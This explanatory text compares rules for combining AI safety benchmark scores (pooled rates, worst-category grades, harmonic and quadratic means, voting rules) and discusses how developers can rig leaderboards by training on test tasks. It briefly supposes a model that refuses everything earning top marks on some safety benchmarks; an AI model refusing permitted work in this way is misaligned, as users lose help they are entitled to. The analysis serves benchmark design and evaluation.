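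An average of these benchmarks gives double weight to what HarmBench and SORRY-Bench share, because the two make up a quarter of the total and measure nearly the same thing. A worst-category rule avoids this double counting. But if all twelve categories of a benchmark measured one trait equally well, chance would mostly determine which category scored worst, and an average would be better.

Benchmarks are harder to combine when their scores run in opposite directions. Averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, for example, cancels out part of what they measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show this by using only 25 well-chosen prompts to estimate how models rank on the average. Their estimate has a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. The correlation rises to 0.96 when they reverse the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three scores run in the same direction.

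But a more coherent score isn't necessarily a better grade. With OR-Bench-Hard reversed, a model that refuses everything gets top marks on all three. A buyer who wants a useful model needs OR-Bench-Hard scored in its original direction. The lower of the two kinds of score is then more informative than their average, because a model can't get a good result by refusing everything or by answering everything.

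The strongest reason to grade traits separately is that some are unrelated. A model's truthfulness has almost no relationship to how strictly it refuses requests, so very different models could get the same average. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) instead models safety as a single ability. This helps shorten tests, but the three-factor result suggests that it won't work across a varied set of benchmarks.

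A high correlation between two benchmarks doesn't justify letting a good score on one offset a bad score on the other in a trigger. A correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variance in one benchmark unexplained by the other, and the model that departs from the pattern may be the one with the dangerous gap. Correlations also don't measure severity. Even if the violation rates for hate and weapons were perfectly correlated, a weapons violation would still be worse.

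### One benchmark, several traits

The same problem exists inside a single benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the HELM Safety results of 81 models to test whether one trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain the scores. On three of the four datasets that might measure this trait, models passed 92% to 94% of the prompts on average, which left too few differences to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%.

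One trait was not enough to explain the HarmBench results. A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out answers clearly better than the best single-trait model. The first two traits correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what an AI model has memorized.

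One analysis of HarmBench covers 398 prompts, of which 100 are about copyright and 56 are about chemical and biological weapons. A pooled HarmBench score therefore gives song lyrics and book passages nearly twice as much weight as chemical and biological weapons.

Combining these traits also distorts comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability and found 13 prompts on which the two companies' models performed differently. When they scored the three kinds of request separately, only one of those prompts still showed a difference. They caution that this doesn't rule out real differences between the developers, because they estimated the separate abilities from the same prompts they were checking, and those estimates can already include such differences.

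### How much do rankings depend on the rule?

The choice of formula usually makes little difference to the ranking as a whole. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) ranks 42 small models that process images and text, and its ranking correlates at 0.94 or more with those produced by the plain mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting a model about moral and safety questions, found that replacing the harmonic mean with the plain mean raised one method's score from 0.224 to 0.392 but moved no method by more than one place. Tripling the weight on robustness left the order in *SPQR* (2025) almost unchanged. These findings agree with the *ATLAS* results for long texts.

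But two rankings can be highly correlated and still differ in ways that matter to individual developers. Among 42 models, a correlation of 0.94 allows a typical shift of four places, and in *PRISM-VLM* a model's rank differed by up to ten places between the plain and harmonic means. The recalculated HELM scores also showed that a pass mark can separate models even when their order doesn't change.

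Gates tend to change rankings more than switching to a different average does. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked models for medical use by which of two answers clinicians preferred. It then let the clinicians' explicit ratings of harm and accuracy override those preferences, and the order changed materially. Part of that change may be because the models had not all handled the same mix of tasks.

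Voting rules are a third option. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposed them because a plain average assumes all the scores are of the same kind. These rules treat the ranking of models on each metric or task as a vote, so unlike scores don't have to be put on one scale.

Combining results by majority vote or by average rank can make the order of models unstable. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applied majority voting to results from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. On formal logic, with accuracy, speed and brevity each counting as one vote, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. The paper found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles, but adding one more model then reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

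Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule avoids every such problem. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions. If every metric ranks one model above another, the overall ranking must do the same. The order of two models must not depend on where a third is ranked, and no single metric may always determine the result. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real metrics don't produce every possible set of rankings. For 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, the rankings in all 57 subjects had a structure that rules out cycles. Averages and worst-category rules avoid the problem by using the scores themselves, but only if those scores are comparable.

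### What each rule rewards a developer for fixing

A pooled rate counts every violation equally, whatever its category. A developer therefore gains most by starting with the violations that take the least work to prevent, which may be in a mild category with many easy cases, and leaving rare and difficult failures until last.

Under a worst-category rule, the grade depends only on the lowest-scoring category. Once the developer has raised that category to the level of the second worst, it has to improve both to raise the grade further. This encourages developers to work on their weakest categories, but it doesn't reward progress elsewhere, and a developer could let its best categories get worse. Random error also misdirects the effort. If all twelve categories are equally safe, the one that scores worst will probably score better on the next test without any work, and whatever the developer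 did in between will seem to have helped.

With a harmonic mean, a small improvement in a category raises the grade in proportion to 1/s², where s is the category's score. Improving a score of 0.3 therefore raises the grade nine times as much as improving a score of 0.9 by the same amount. But improving a score of 0.92 raises it only 18% more than improving a score close to 1, so developers that score well in every category have little extra reason to work on their weakest one.

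Some developers may train on the test itself. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on for its model to top the leaderboard. They assumed the model would then get a perfect score on those tasks and do no worse on the rest, which favours the cheating developer. The table gives the median across models for two benchmarks of ability.

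| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. It is hard to manipulate because someone trying to cheat has to overtake other models on many tasks. Under a plain mean, that person's best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement until the mean is high enough.

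Gordienko and colleagues didn't include a worst-category rule, but the same reasoning applies to it. To overtake the leading rival, a developer would have to train on every category where its system scores below the rival's lowest category score. That may be one category for a system with a single weak spot, or all twelve for a system that is weak throughout. Publishers who use this rule therefore especially need to keep prompts secret and replace them regularly.

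### The best case for each rule

The pooled rate is the rule least affected by chance and by category boundaries. If the prompts were a fair sample of what people ask and every violation did equal harm, it would also equal the expected harm per request, and no other rule would be better for comparing two systems. Neither condition holds, because publishers choose prompts to cover hazards rather than to match real use, and some violations do far more harm than others. Weights could fix both problems in principle, but few people agree on how much worse it is to help someone make a nerve agent than to write an insult.

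The best argument for a worst-category rule is that attackers choose where to attack, so a good average doesn't protect against someone who can try every method. This argument is strongest when the categories are different ways of attacking the same target. Someone who wants a pathogen will use whichever jailbreak works, so the most successful one matters most. The argument is weaker when the categories are different hazards, because that person won't settle for a defamatory article instead. Across hazards, the public's protection comes from a separate limit for each one, set according to its severity, rather than from one grade equal to the highest rate.

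A second argument for a worst-category rule is that the publisher of a general grade doesn't know which hazard matters to a particular buyer, and a grade equal to the lowest category grade never overstates safety in any category tested. Vidgen and colleagues chose the rule for this reason. But the rule can understate safety, and if nearly every system gets the lowest grade because of one difficult or badly measured category, buyers will learn to ignore the grade.

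A partly compensatory rule can reduce both problems if it works on violation rates. One option is the quadratic mean, √(Σrₖ² / K), which gives large rates extra weight. Li and colleagues' Libra formula does this with two scores. If a system's violation rate is 0.5% in eleven categories and 12% in the twelfth, the plain average is 1.5%, the quadratic mean is 3.5% and the worst rate is 12%. Random error also distorts the quadratic mean less than it distorts the worst rate. If the true rate is 1% in every category, the measured quadratic mean is about 1.05% with 1,000 prompts per category and 1.4% with 100.

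The quadratic mean is hard for a reader to interpret. A pooled rate of 1.5% means 15 violations in every 1,000 responses, and a worst rate of 12% is the violation rate in one identifiable category. A quadratic mean of 3.5% gives neither the overall rate nor the rate in a particular category. It also still lets a large enough improvement in other categories offset a rise in the weapons rate.
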